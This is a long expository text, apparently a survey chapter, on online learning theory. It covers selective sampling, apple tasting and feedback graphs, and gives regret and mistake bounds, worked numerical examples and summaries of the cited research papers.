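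Without a perfect expert, the learner runs Hedge with importance weighting. Let A be the share of the total weight on experts that predict 1. The learner predicts 1 with probability A and checks with probability

$$q = \min\{4A(1-A) + \eta/3,\; 1\}$$

For ten experts and a million rounds, where η is about 0.0043, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Weight on the leading answer | Probability of a check |
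|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 36% |
| 99% | 4.1% |
| 99.9% | 0.54% |
| 100% | 0.14% |

The formula comes from the Hedge proof. Suppose experts with a share x of the weight are wrong in a round, so the learner's expected loss is x. The learner checks with probability q, and if it does, the weight of the wrong experts is multiplied by $e^{-\eta/q}$. The proof requires x to exceed 1/η times the expected drop in the logarithm of the total weight by at most η/8. For small η the excess is about ηx(1 − x)/(2q), which is at most η/8 if q is at least 4x(1 − x). The learner can calculate 4x(1 − x) before it sees the label, because x is either A or 1 − A and both give the same value. The extra η/3 covers the approximation error.

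The regret bound is therefore exactly the same as in the full-information setting, 1,073 in the running example. The learner divides by a small q only when the experts nearly agree, and those rounds have little noise to magnify, whereas a coin with a fixed bias magnifies the noise in every round.

The number of checks depends on the stream. If one expert's expected loss is lower than every other's by at least Δ in each round, Castro and colleagues prove that the number is of order √T/Δ², up to logarithmic factors. The learner checks often at first, then the weight concentrates on the best expert and the probability of checking falls to between η/3 and 4η/3. However, the constants are large. For ten experts and a million rounds, the bound exceeds the number of rounds unless Δ is at least 0.35. For a billion rounds and Δ = 0.1, the bound is 525 million checks.

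In their simulations, the selective learner did much better than the theorem guarantees. The inputs were random numbers between 0 and 1, the 225 experts were cut-offs spread evenly over that range, and each game lasted 50,000 rounds. Labels were noisiest near the true cut-off of ½. In one version, even the best expert was wrong 37.5% of the time. Averaged over 500 runs, the selective learner's regret was only slightly higher than that of a learner that saw every label, and it used far fewer labels.

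The theorem can't explain this, because neighbouring cut-offs are almost equally good. In the version just described, moving the cut-off by one step raises the error rate by only about 0.001 percentage points. But neighbouring cut-offs also agree on almost every input, so the learner can skip most checks without finding out which is best.

### Streams that leave nothing to save

These results are consistent with the worst-case bound. Every learner with m checks has a regret of at least 0.14·T/√m on some stream with two experts, whereas the selective learner guarantees a regret of at most √((T/2) ln 2) on every such stream, or 589 for a million rounds. A learner with a fixed budget can therefore match this guarantee only if the budget covers at least 5.7% of the rounds, whatever T is.

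These results are consistent because the selective learner has no fixed budget of checks. Its regret bound is the same on all streams, but the number of checks it makes varies. A learner that decides when to check by flipping a fixed-rate coin makes about the same number of checks on streams of equal length, but its regret bound varies.

On the hard stream, the two experts disagree in every round. The better expert is right 50.025% of the time, which makes learning hard over a million rounds even with full information. If the weights reflected the true difference exactly, this expert would still have only 76% of the weight by the end, and the learner would check with probability 72% because it would still be unsure which expert is better.

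If the number of checks is capped at m, the T/√m bound applies again. With a cap of 10,000, an adversary could make the experts disagree from the first round, and the learner would use up its checks in the first few percent of a million rounds.

### Margins of linear classifiers

Many learners have no list of experts to compare. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the input by a weight and adds up the results. The sign of this sum, the margin, is the prediction, and its size is a rough measure of confidence. The rule of Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Zaniboni (2006), in *Worst-Case Analysis of Selective Sampling for Linear Classification*, is to check with probability

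$$\frac{b}{b + |\text{margin}|}$$

where b is a constant that sets how freely the learner spends checks.

With b = 0.5 and weights of (4, −2.9), the input (0.6, 0.8) has a margin of 2.4 − 2.32 = 0.08. It is close to the boundary, so the learner checks it with probability 86%. The input (0.8, −0.6) has a margin of 4.94, so the learner checks it with probability 9%. If the learner checks the first input and its label is −1, the Perceptron algorithm subtracts the input from the weights, which become (3.4, −3.7). The input's margin is then −0.92, so the classifier now labels it correctly.

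The mistake bound compares the learner with any fixed weight vector u. Let X be the length of the longest input and γ a target margin, and let L be the total amount by which u falls short of that margin on the correct side. The expected number of mistakes, including unchecked ones, is at most

$$\left(1 + \frac{X^2}{2b}\right)\frac{L}{\gamma} + \frac{\|u\|^2\,(2b + X^2)^2}{8b\gamma^2}$$

If some u of length 1 separates the two classes with margin γ, then L = 0, and setting b = X²/2 reduces the bound to (X/γ)². For X = 1 and γ = 0.1, the bound is 100 mistakes, however long the stream. The Perceptron has the same bound when it receives every label.

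The proof uses a term that the standard Perceptron proof drops. Correcting a mistake moves the weights closer to a suitably scaled u, and this progress is greater when the mistake was more confident. After scaling, the progress from a checked mistake is at least b + |margin|. The learner checks with probability b/(b + |margin|), so the average progress per mistake is at least b at any level of confidence. The expert algorithms rely on the same balance. They rarely check confident predictions, but they learn more from each error those checks catch.

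The theorem doesn't limit the number of checks. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues tested whether the rule saves labels in practice on 40,000 Reuters news stories, with a separate yes-or-no task for each of the 50 most common topics. They compared it with random checks at seven rates between 29% and 72%. The learner classified the stories better with the margin rule than with random checks at the same rate, and the advantage was largest when labels were scarce. Over a wide range of b, the learner did about as well as it did when given every label. A version that adjusts b automatically has better theoretical guarantees but did slightly worse in the tests.

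### Noisy labels and wasted checks

*Selective Sampling and Active Learning from Single and Multiple Teachers* (Dekel, Gentile and Sridharan, 2012) limits both regret and the number of checks by assuming that the label of input x is positive with probability (1 + u·x)/2, for some fixed, unknown vector u. An adversary may still choose the inputs. If u·x = 0.8, reviewers call the input positive 90% of the time, and if u·x = 0, they do so half the time. Regret is how many more errors the learner makes than a predictor that knows u.

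The learner estimates u·x from the labels it has checked and calculates a margin of error θ. It checks a new label only if the estimate is within θ of zero, so the sign of u·x is still in doubt. After k checks of similar inputs, θ is roughly proportional to 1/√k. It is large for an input unlike any the learner has checked.

Let T_ε be the number of rounds in which u·x is within ε of zero. For inputs with d numbers, the following bounds hold with high probability for every ε, up to constants:

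$$R_T \lesssim \varepsilon T_\varepsilon + \frac{d\log T}{\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{checks} \lesssim T_\varepsilon + \frac{d^2\log^2 T}{\varepsilon^2}$$

When the label is nearly a coin flip, either prediction is about equally good, so the round adds at most ε to the regret. The learner may still use a check on it, and a stream full of such inputs wastes checks on labels that hardly affect the regret.

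If the inputs are random, the bounds depend on how common near-coin-flips are. Suppose the share of inputs within ε of zero is at most proportional to ε^α. Then the rates, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors except in the last row, are as follows:

| α | Checks | Total regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no restriction) | T | √T |
| 1 | T^(2/3) | T^(1/3) |
| 2 | √T | T^(1/4) |
| ∞ (no near-coin-flips) | log² T | log T |

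The first row is again the worst case, in which checking everything gives √T regret. Dekel and colleagues note that these regret rates are generally the best possible for a given number of checks.

As with experts, the constants are far from practical. Suppose the learner repeatedly sees the same input, whose label is positive 55% of the time. With an acceptable failure probability of 1%, the formula for θ makes the learner check this input about 60,000 times before it stops. An ordinary 99% confidence interval would rule out a tie after about 700 checks.

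Dependence on low noise is common in this field. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* reports that learners that choose which labels to request provably need exponentially fewer in noise-free and some low-noise cases, but that little is known beyond those cases. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, avoids assuming low noise by letting the learner decline to predict, for a controlled penalty, when it is uncertain. Once the learner has established that a question is close to a coin flip, it can abstain instead of requesting more labels. This restores the exponential reduction in labels without any condition on the noise.

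### Different classes of rules

How much selective checking saves also depends on which rules the learner has to choose from. Suppose each answer has a random risk score between 0 and 1, and answers that score above an unknown cut-off are unsafe. The learner is unsure only about scores between the highest known to be safe and the lowest known to be unsafe. After t rounds, the next score falls into this gap with probability about 2/(t + 1). A learner that checks every answer in the gap therefore makes about 28 checks in a million rounds and no mistakes on the answers it leaves unchecked.

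Now suppose the unsafe scores form a short interval somewhere on the scale. As long as every label comes back safe, the interval could be anywhere the learner hasn't checked. For example, if the scale is divided into 20,000 equal parts and one of them, picked at random, is unsafe, the learner can test at most half of the parts with 10,000 checks. It therefore has at least an even chance of never finding the unsafe part, which receives about 50 of the million scores. The number of mistakes here falls only in proportion to 1/m, as it does with Helmbold and Panizza's lone dissenters.

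Hanneke and Yang (2021), in *Toward a General Theory of Online Selective Sampling*, study this trade-off for random streams and all classes of finite VC dimension, a standard measure of a class's richness that is 1 for cut-offs and 2 for intervals. They ask how the lowest achievable number of mistakes depends on the number of checks and on T, both for general classes and for examples built to show particular features of this relationship. They describe the theory as much less developed than that of pool-based active learning, where the learner can pick any example from a large collection and its mistakes while learning are not counted. Huang, Salgia and Zhao (2019), in *Disagreement-based Active Learning in Online Settings*, minimize the number of checks subject to a limit on prediction errors.

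*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) gives bounds for adversarial inputs and more than two possible labels. These bounds again contain the number of near-ties, but they replace the dimension d with the eluder dimension, which measures how long a sequence of inputs can keep surprising a learner who knows the answers to all the earlier ones. The paper also proves that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable in the worst case. Its lower bound uses the star number, a related quantity that is large for classes with many possible lone exceptions, like the short intervals above.

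### When to check over the course of training

Most of this work fixes the form of the checking rule and then analyses it. In *Towards optimal selection schedules for online active learning*, Cui, Mignacco and Mori (2026) instead look for the best rule at each stage of training. They consider a linear classifier with a very large number of input dimensions, normally distributed inputs, and labels without noise. The learner either makes a prediction or asks for the label, so it can't be wrong in a checked round. If the label shows that its prediction would have been wrong, the weights change by an amount proportional to the margin.

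The best rule depends on the goal. If only the final error rate matters and the number of checks is limited, the learner should skip its most confident predictions, because they are rarely wrong, and its least confident ones, because they lead to corrections too small to be worth a check. The best schedule the paper found checks a band of intermediate margins, which narrows as training proceeds. Its advantage over the alternatives is largest when few checks are allowed.

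If each mistake during learning adds 1 to the total loss and each check adds c, the least confident predictions are worth checking after all, because a check prevents a likely mistake. A learner that considers only the current round should check whenever its probability of being wrong is at least c. As the classifier improves, fewer inputs meet this condition, and the margin below which the learner checks shrinks as 1/t. With a suitable learning rate, the numbers of mistakes and checks both grow only as log T. In the previous section, where no rule was perfect, the total loss grew as T^(2/3).

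A learner that considers only the current round undervalues early checks, which also prevent later mistakes. If the penalty for a check is more than half the penalty for a mistake, this learner would never check, since a blind guess is wrong only half the time. Cui, Mignacco and Mori optimized the schedule of checks over the whole game. Their schedule checks more at the beginning, and its advantage grows as the penalty for checking increases.

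They also tested a simple rule that checks when the margin is below K/t. It compared well with older methods, including the b/(b + |margin|) rule, on artificial data and on chest X-rays of patients with possible pneumonia, with a penalty of 0.2 per check. They tuned each method in hindsight, which an operator could not do. With the K from their theory, the rule did worse at higher penalties.

For neural networks, the size of the output can be a poor guide to which labels to request. Cui and colleagues trained a network with two hidden units and found that the inputs selected by a threshold on its output barely overlapped with those selected by the best one-round rule. The best rule uses the activity of each hidden unit, and calculating it requires knowing the true boundary, so it serves as a benchmark rather than a practical method.

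### Confident errors that nobody checks

A learner that checks mainly when it is unsure gets an unrepresentative sample of its own errors. Suppose that 10,000 of a million predictions are uncertain and 40% of those are wrong, while the other 990,000 are confident and 1% of those are wrong. The learner checks all the uncertain predictions and 0.5% of the confident ones. It finds about 4,050 errors in 14,950 checks, an error rate of 27%, although the true rate across all predictions is 1.39%. The confident group contains 71% of all the errors, but the learner finds only about 50 of those 9,900.

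Importance weighting corrects the estimate by counting each error found among the confident predictions as 200 errors, which brings the total to the correct figure of about 13,900. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2009) uses this correction to remove sampling bias when training classifiers. It works only if every prediction has some chance of being checked, because weighting can't account for errors in predictions that can never be checked.

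The rule of Dekel, Gentile and Sridharan sets the probability of checking to zero when the estimate is further than θ from zero. They prove that, with high probability, every unchecked prediction then matches the best predictor's. But the proof depends on their model of the labels. Suppose 2% of inputs belong to a group that the classifier confidently labels safe but that is unsafe in a way no linear rule can capture. The learner may stop checking this group and make up to 20,000 errors in a million rounds without detecting any. Because θ is large for unfamiliar inputs, the rule offers some protection if the group looks different from all earlier inputs, but none if it looks familiar. Asking for help on unfamiliar inputs is a separate line of research.

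The same can happen when the relation between inputs and labels changes over time. A classifier whose confident predictions were correct last year may be wrong this year, and its old margins don't show the change. *Selective Sampling with Drift* (2014) therefore compares the learner with a sequence of changing classifiers instead of a single fixed one, and counts the learner's mistakes in unchecked rounds too.

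The usual remedy is a floor, a minimum probability of a check that applies however confident the learner is. The formula of Castro, Hellström and van Erven contains one, the η/3 term, which is 0.14% in the running example. If an expert with nearly all the weight starts to make mistakes, the learner misses about 700 of them on average before it catches one. It then counts that one as 700 mistakes, which cuts the expert's weight by a factor of about 20. Castro et al.'s regret bound holds for any higher probability of a check, so an operator can raise the floor without losing the guarantee.

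Regret bounds do not cover errors that all the experts share. Checking a round where every expert is wrong can't help the learner choose among them, but it can show the operator that none of them is good enough. This is a reason to keep a minimum rate of checking even when the regret bound doesn't require one.

How high should the floor be? Suppose there are k kinds of confident error, and that catching one example of a kind is enough to correct it. With a floor of f, about k/f errors occur before the learner has caught one of each, and the floor itself uses fT checks. If a check costs c errors, the total is smallest at

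$$f = \sqrt{\frac{k}{cT}}, \qquad \text{total cost} = 2\sqrt{kcT}$$

For ten kinds, a million rounds and c = 1, the best floor is about 0.32% and the total is about 6,300, split evenly between errors and checks. If the learner needs several examples to correct each kind, both the best floor and the total are higher.

A floor is much less effective against rare errors. At 0.14%, it produces about 1,430 checks of confident predictions in a million rounds. If none of these checks finds an error, the operator can be 95% sure only that the error rate among confident predictions is below about 0.21%, so there could still be about 2,100 errors. Random checks at this rate would probably miss a single error that could do serious harm.

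## Feedback only on accepted items: apple tasting

In selective sampling, the learner can request the true label whenever its prediction is uncertain. A bank deciding on loans can't do this, because the only way to find out whether an applicant will repay is to lend the money. The bank therefore discovers when it has approved someone who defaults, but not when it has rejected someone who would have repaid.

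In *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992) formulated a variant of online learning in which the learner accepts or rejects each item and sees its true label only if it accepts. A false accept (letting in a bad item) and a false reject (turning away a good one) each add 1 to the loss. The name refers to a person who can tell whether an apple is rotten only by biting into it. The learner checks an item by accepting it, which adds to the loss only if the item is bad. The number of checks is not limited, and checking adds no separate loss.

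Raman and colleagues give an example with more serious consequences than spam filtering, in which a court predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend. If the court keeps someone in prison because it expects a new crime, it never learns whether that person would have committed one.

Learners designed for full information can fail badly here, because they get no feedback when they wrongly reject an item and so cannot eliminate the rules that made the mistake. A spam filter that wrongly concludes that all messages from a certain clinic are spam may never stop rejecting them.

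### Accepting some items the learner would reject

Helmbold and colleagues found a simple repair. Start with any deterministic learner that, when it sees every label and some rule is perfect, makes at most M₊ false accepts and M₋ false rejects. Call it the base learner. Then, in each round:

1. If the base learner would accept the item, accept it.
2. If the base learner would reject the item, accept it anyway with probability p.
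3. After accepting, show the item and its label to the base learner. After rejecting, leave the base learner as it was.

The base learner now receives only part of the stream. But the perfect rule is also right on that part, so both limits still hold for the mistakes the base learner makes on it.

Its false accepts are all visible, so there are at most M₊ of them. When it wants to reject a good item, the coin catches the error with probability p, so on average 1/p such errors occur for each one caught. After M₋ catches there are no more to come, which limits the false rejects to about M₋/p. Finally, the coin lets in some items that really are bad, at most pT on average. The total is at most

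$$M_+ + \frac{M_-}{p} + pT$$

Raising p catches false rejects sooner but lets in more bad items. The two terms are equal at p = √(M₋/T), where the bound becomes

$$M_+ + 2\sqrt{T M_-}$$

For T = 10,000 and M₊ = M₋ = 4, the learner accepts p = 2% of the items it would otherwise reject. The bound is 4 + 200 + 200 = 404 mistakes, or about 4% of all decisions. With full information, the same base learner would make at most eight mistakes. Over a million rounds, p falls to 0.2% and the bound rises to 4,004, which is 0.4% of decisions.

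### Trading false rejects for false accepts

In this bound, T multiplies M₋ but not M₊, so a base learner should avoid false rejects even if that means more false accepts.

The extreme version accepts every item that at least one surviving rule would accept, so it never makes a false reject and doesn't need the coin. All its mistakes are visible, and each one eliminates at least one rule, so with N rules it makes at most N − 1 mistakes, however long the stream. In the earlier example with risk scores from 1 to 7 and eight possible cut-offs, it makes at most seven mistakes, compared with at most three under full information.

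This works badly for large classes. With a million cut-offs, the learner could make 999,999 mistakes. Raman and colleagues show how to calculate the compromises in between. They use the apple tree, a version of the question tree used to define the Littlestone dimension. In an apple tree of width w, a path ends as soon as it contains w answers of "good", and the depth limits the length of the other paths. Let D_w be the depth of the deepest apple tree of width w that the class shatters. Then some base learner makes at most w − 1 false rejects and at most D_w false accepts.

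This base learner keeps track of the surviving rules and of how many false rejects it is still allowed. It accepts an item if a verdict of "bad" would reduce the depth of the deepest tree, so each false accept lowers the depth by at least one. Otherwise it rejects, and a false reject lowers the width by one without increasing the depth.

For cut-offs, D_w follows from counting the paths in the tree, because each path needs a cut-off of its own. With a million cut-offs and a million rounds, the bounds are:

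| False rejects allowed (w − 1) | Most false accepts (D_w) | Bound on all mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 | 3,413 |
| 2 | 181 | 3,009 |
| 3 | 70 | 3,534 |
| 19 | 19 | 8,737 |

The last row gives the bound for a base learner that treats both kinds of mistake alike, as Littlestone's algorithm does. Allowing only two false rejects cuts that bound by almost two thirds. The bound in the first row doesn't depend on T, but it becomes the lowest of the five only after about 250 billion rounds.

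### Three possible rates

The effective width W of a class is the smallest w for which D_w is finite. Raman and colleagues prove that for a class of Littlestone dimension d, the best achievable expected number of mistakes M in the realizable setting satisfies

$$\tfrac18 \min\left\{\max\left\{\sqrt{(W-1)T},\; d\right\},\; T\right\} \;\le\; M \;\le\; D_W + 2\sqrt{(W-1)T}$$

As T grows, the number of mistakes stays below a constant if W = 1, grows as √T if W is finite but at least 2, and grows in proportion to T if W is infinite. With full information, it either stays below a constant or grows in proportion to T. W is finite whenever the Littlestone dimension is, so a class that is learnable with full information remains learnable under apple tasting, but its number of mistakes may grow as √T instead of staying below a constant.

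Every finite class has W = 1, including the one with a million cut-offs. The constant is then D₁, which may be larger than the number of decisions made in practice, so for large classes the table is a better guide than the rate.

Whether feedback comes from accepted or rejected items can matter more than the size of the hypothesis class. Suppose a mailbox has exactly one legitimate sender, not identified to the filter in advance, and everyone else sends spam. With full information, the filter can reject everything until the feedback shows that a rejected message was legitimate, so it makes only one mistake. With apple tasting feedback, a filter that rejects everything never gets this correction.

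An adversary can exploit that over 10,000 rounds by sending 100 messages in a row from each of 100 senders. If the filter is at least 50% likely to let through at least one of a sender's messages, the adversary makes that sender a spammer, and the filter makes at least half a mistake on average. If the filter is less likely than that to let any through, the adversary makes that sender the legitimate one, and the filter blocks at least 50 good messages on average. The filter either faces the legitimate sender or averages at least half a mistake on each of 100 spammers, so it makes at least 50 mistakes on average in both cases. Over T rounds, the number of mistakes is at least of order √T.

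If the labels are reversed, one unknown sender is a spammer and everyone else is legitimate. The filter can then accept everything until the first spam message arrives and block its sender from then on, making only one mistake. Both classes have a Littlestone dimension of 1, but the first has an effective width of 2 and the second has an effective width of 1. If staff inspected the spam folder instead of the inbox, the first class would be easy and the second hard.

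### When no rule is perfect

The conversion needs a perfect rule. In the agnostic setting, where no rule has to be perfect, Raman and colleagues prove that the minimax regret lies between √(dT/8) and 3√(dT ln T), answering a question Helmbold and colleagues had left open. For d = 3 and a million rounds, these bounds are about 612 and 19,300. The lower bound holds even under full information, where other researchers have removed the logarithmic factor from the upper bound. Raman and colleagues left open whether it can also be removed for apple tasting.

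Their learner is a form of Hedge, adapted from an algorithm for feedback graphs. If experts holding a fraction A of the total weight would accept an item, the learner accepts it with probability (1 − η)A + η, and it estimates the losses by importance weighting. With N experts, its regret is at most 3√(T ln N). For ten experts and a million rounds, this bound is about 4,550, and the learner accepts at least 0.11% of the items that every expert would reject.

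An infinite class needs a finite set of experts to represent it. Each expert runs Littlestone's algorithm but reverses its prediction in up to d chosen rounds. It treats the resulting predictions as the true labels, so it needs no feedback. There are at most T^d experts, and for any rule in the class, one of them makes the same predictions as the rule in every round. Since ln(T^d) = d ln T, the bound for experts gives the bound for the class.

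A learner can't achieve √T regret if every check adds a fixed amount to its regret. In the earlier example, with the same ten experts and each check counted as one error, the total was about 31,400. Apple tasting allows lower regret because a check adds little when accepting and rejecting are almost equally good. Suppose 50.5% of one kind of item are bad, so rejecting them is better by 0.01 errors per item. The learner needs on the order of 10,000 acceptances to establish this. These add only about 100 errors compared with rejecting the same items, whereas 10,000 checks counted as one error each would add 10,000.

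### Doing without the coin

An adversary can exploit a fixed schedule of tests here too, by putting good items between the tests. This is a reason to approve some loans at random, though a lender may not want to.

Raman and colleagues found a deterministic method for classes with a Littlestone dimension of 1. In the example with one legitimate sender, the filter counts the rejected messages from each sender separately. When a sender's count reaches r, the filter accepts that sender's next message as a test. Each test requires r earlier rejections, so there are at most T/r tests. The filter also rejects at most r messages from the legitimate sender before testing that sender. With r = √T, the method makes at most 1 + 2√T mistakes, which is 201 for 10,000 rounds.

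Raman and colleagues conjectured that deterministic learners can learn every class of finite Littlestone dimension d. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) confirmed this with a learner that makes at most on the order of √(dT log T) mistakes over T rounds in the realizable setting. For some classes, no deterministic learner can do better. Randomized learners need only √(dT), so deterministic learners make more mistakes by at most a factor of order √(log T).

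The gap between deterministic and randomized learners is much wider if the best rule makes k errors. For classes that are hard under apple tasting feedback, Chase and Mehalel find that over T rounds, deterministic learners make on the order of √(kT) mistakes and randomized ones about k + √T, up to logarithmic factors. For a million rounds and k = 1,000, that is roughly 32,000 mistakes compared with 2,000.

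The counting method suggests why. An adversary who knows when the next test will be can make the legitimate sender's rare bad message arrive then. The sender fails the test and the count starts again. This can happen k times, with r wrong rejections each time, so the total is about kr + T/r, whose minimum over r is 2√(kT). If the tests are random, the adversary can't time the bad messages this way.

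### Choosing which item to try next

*Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) studies the setting in which the learner receives all n items at the start and picks their order. For example, a company that is hiring can read all the applications before deciding whom to interview and in what order, while a loan desk has to deal with applicants as they come.

For some classes the difference is very large. If the cut-off between safe and unsafe can be any number between 0 and 1, an adversary who chooses the items one at a time can force a number of mistakes proportional to T. A learner that sees all the scores in advance can accept items in increasing order of score. It makes at most one mistake, on the first unsafe item, because it then rejects every item with a higher score.

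When only one sender is legitimate, choosing the order hardly helps. Devale and colleagues prove that with 100 messages from each of 100 senders, any learner can be forced to make at least 66 mistakes in expectation. The learner must either try many senders, nearly all of them spammers, or risk missing the legitimate one.

This difficulty reappears in the general theory. The number of mistakes grows at least as √n if there are arbitrarily large sets of items for which the class contains a rule that accepts none of the items and, for each item, a rule that accepts only that one. If such sets have a maximum size, the number of mistakes is at most of order log n, and for some classes, including cut-offs, it is constant. If the VC dimension is infinite, the number of mistakes is proportional to n.

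For any class of finite VC dimension, the algorithm makes at most about √n mistakes, up to a logarithmic factor. It ignores rules that would accept only a few of the remaining items, since wrongly rejecting those items adds few mistakes. It accepts an item when most of the other rules would accept it. If the item turns out to be bad, the algorithm discards every rule that would have accepted it.

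In the agnostic setting, the regret grows as √n for every class of finite VC dimension, again up to a logarithmic factor. The order of the items makes no difference to the upper bound, because the learner in the proof goes through them in an arbitrary order and benefits only from having seen them all in advance.

### Predictions with several permitted answers

Mistakes can go unnoticed, as false rejects do in apple tasting, even in problems with nothing to accept or reject. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) considers a learner that predicts the set of symbols that can come next in a computer program whose syntax it doesn't know. The prediction is wrong if it leaves out the symbol that comes next or includes one that the syntax forbids. The learner notices the first kind of mistake immediately but may never notice the second, because a forbidden symbol doesn't appear.

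Any apple tasting problem translates into this setting. A good item permits only the label 1, and a bad item permits both 0 and 1. Predicting {1} means accepting the item, and predicting {0, 1} means rejecting it. If the learner predicts {0, 1} for a good item, it sees the label 1, which fits the prediction, so it doesn't discover that the prediction was too broad.

Kosoy proves that, for every class and every number of rounds, the best deterministic learners make exactly the same worst-case number of mistakes in the two settings. Ambiguous learning with finitely many labels also has the same three rates, up to logarithmic factors. The match doesn't extend to randomized learners. Randomness can at most halve the number of mistakes in a translated problem, whereas its advantage in apple tasting can grow with T. An apple taster that accepts a good item learns that it is good, but in the translated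 problem the label 1 could equally have come from a bad item.

### What accepting has to reveal, and who bears the cost

All these results assume that accepting an item reveals the truth about it. In practice the evidence is often incomplete. Users can report spam that reaches their inbox, but many of them just delete it. Suppose that only a share r of accepted items reveal their labels, at random, and that the learner knows which ones. Both kinds of error then take 1/r times as many occurrences to correct, and the bound for the conversion becomes

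$$\frac{M_+}{r} + 2\sqrt{\frac{T M_-}{r}}$$

At r = 10%, the bound in the example with 10,000 rounds rises from 404 to about 1,305.

Missing labels do more harm if the learner can't tell them from good ones. A filter that treats every unreported message as legitimate will learn from unreported spam as if users had approved it. A base learner that assumes a perfect rule exists may then discard that rule, and the bound no longer holds.

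Late labels cause a different problem. A borrower may take years to default, and until then the loan desk can repeat the same false accept with every similar applicant. The limit of M₊ false accepts assumes that the base learner can correct each one before the next item arrives.

Both kinds of mistake also count equally in this model. If a false accept does a times as much harm as a false reject, the best p is √(M₋/(aT)) and the bound becomes aM₊ + 2√(aTM₋). For a = 25, the learner in the example accepts 0.4% of the items it would otherwise reject. The bound on bad items accepted because of the coin drops from 200 to 40, but the bound on good items wrongly rejected rises from 200 to 1,000.

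A bank that sets p this way minimizes a total whose two parts fall on different people. The extra defaults lose the bank money and leave some of the borrowers with debts they can't repay. Less exploration hurts the applicants the bank wrongly rejects, and it has little reason to count them because they never appear in the default figures. With the coin, the bank can at least estimate their number by importance weighting.

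This kind of exploration is hard to justify if one bad item can do great harm, because the coin flips lead the learner to accept items that the base learner expects to be bad. If a false accept is as harmful as 10,000 false rejects, the bound in the example is 80,000. A learner that rejects every item has a loss of at most 10,000, though it never learns which were good.

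## When checking one output reveals the losses of related outputs

In apple tasting, accepting an item reveals the losses of both actions, and rejecting it reveals nothing. A feedback graph describes rules of this kind for any number of actions. It has one point for each action, and an arrow from a to b means that taking action a reveals the loss of action b. A self-loop, which is an arrow from an action to itself, means that the learner sees the loss of that action when it takes it.

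Suppose an AI system drafts an answer to each question from each of 1,000 prompts and sends one of the drafts. The prompts come from 20 templates, with 50 variants of each. Answers from the same template make the same factual claim, but some state it flatly and others qualify it. To grade the answer that was sent, a reviewer has to find out whether its claim is true, and can then grade the other 49 drafts from that template. The graph therefore has 20 separate groups, and each prompt has a self-loop and an arrow to every other prompt in its group. The learner competes with the best single prompt.

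Mannor and Shamir (2011), in *From Bandits to Experts*, introduced this model to cover the range between full information and bandit feedback, the two standard kinds of feedback. The learner has full information if every action has an arrow to every action, including itself, and bandit feedback if each action has an arrow only to itself. Their main example is web advertising, where a user who clicks on an ad for a holiday in Hawaii would probably have clicked on a similar ad too.

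### Twenty groups instead of a thousand outputs

The independence number α of a graph is the size of the largest set of actions with no arrows between any two of them. It is N for bandit feedback and 1 for full information. In the example, α is 20, because 20 prompts from different groups have no arrows between them, while any 21 prompts include two from the same group. Mannor and Shamir proved that when all arrows run both ways, the best achievable regret is of order √(αT), up to logarithmic factors.

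Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2015), in *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs*, gave an algorithm for all graphs, Exp3.G, which extends EXP3. In each round:

1. Calculate Hedge's probabilities from the estimated total losses.
2. With probability 1 − γ, draw an action from these probabilities. Otherwise, draw one at random from a fixed exploration set.
3. Divide each loss the action reveals by the total probability of all the actions that would have revealed it, and add the result to the estimated total.

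At the start of the example, the learner chooses each prompt with probability 0.1%. Choosing any of 50 prompts reveals a given loss, so the learner sees that loss with probability 5% and counts an error as 20 errors. With bandit feedback, it would count the same error as 1,000 errors.

The regret bound comes from the same proof as for random checks. There the noise term contained 1/q. If $p_i$ is the probability of taking action i and $P_i$ is the probability of seeing its loss, the noise term now contains

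$$\sum_i \frac{p_i}{P_i}$$

Each group adds exactly 1 to this sum, because $P_i$ is the same for all its members and their $p_i$ add up to $P_i$. The sum is therefore 20 in the example, compared with 1,000 for bandit feedback and 1 for full information. These groups need no extra exploration, so γ can be zero, and the best η gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \;\le\; \sqrt{2\alpha T\ln N}$$

For a million rounds, the bound is about 16,600 excess errors with the groups and 117,500 with bandit feedback, a difference of a factor of √50, or about 7. If reviewers grade only a random share q of the answers, both bounds grow by a factor of 1/√q. If they grade 1%, the bound with groups is about 166,000 excess errors, which adds 16.6 percentage points to the error rate, and the bandit bound is larger than the number of rounds.

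The true gain is probably smaller. Chen, He and Zhang (2023), in *On Interpolating Experts and Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved that if group k has $m_k$ members, the minimax regret is of order

$$\sqrt{T\sum_k \ln(m_k+1)}$$

The sum is about 79 for 20 groups of 50 and 693 for 1,000 groups of one, so grouping reduces regret by a factor of about 3, ignoring constants. The best bandit algorithms avoid the ln N that appears in both earlier bounds, but a learner with groups still has to find the best of the 50 prompts in each group. With nineteen single prompts and one group of 981, α is still 20, but the sum is only about 20, which gives roughly half the regret of 20 groups of 50.

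One-way arrows complicate the proof because the sum can then be much larger than α. Suppose 1,000 actions are in a row, and each reveals its own loss and the losses of all the actions before it. Any two actions are linked, so α is 1. But if each action is half as likely to be chosen as the one before it, every term in the sum is about ½ and the total is about 500. A little random exploration keeps the probabilities from becoming that small. Alon and colleagues prove that the sum is then at most of order α, up to a logarithmic factor.

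### Three classes of graph

Alon and colleagues also studied learners that don't always see their own losses. They found that every feedback graph belongs to one of three classes:

| Class | Condition | Small example | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly observable | Each action reveals its own loss, or all the other actions reveal it | Accept or reject an item, as in apple tasting | √(αT) |
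| Weakly observable | Some action reveals each loss, but at least one action fails the condition above | Answer yes, answer no, or ask a reviewer | δ^(1/3)·T^(2/3) |
| Unobservable | No action reveals the loss of at least one action | Answer a user or refer them elsewhere, with no news of what happens next | T |

The rates ignore logarithmic factors and hold when T is at least N³, which is a billion rounds for 1,000 prompts. For strongly observable graphs, however, the upper bound holds for any T, and the lower bound holds when T is at least α³, which is only 8,000 rounds in the example.

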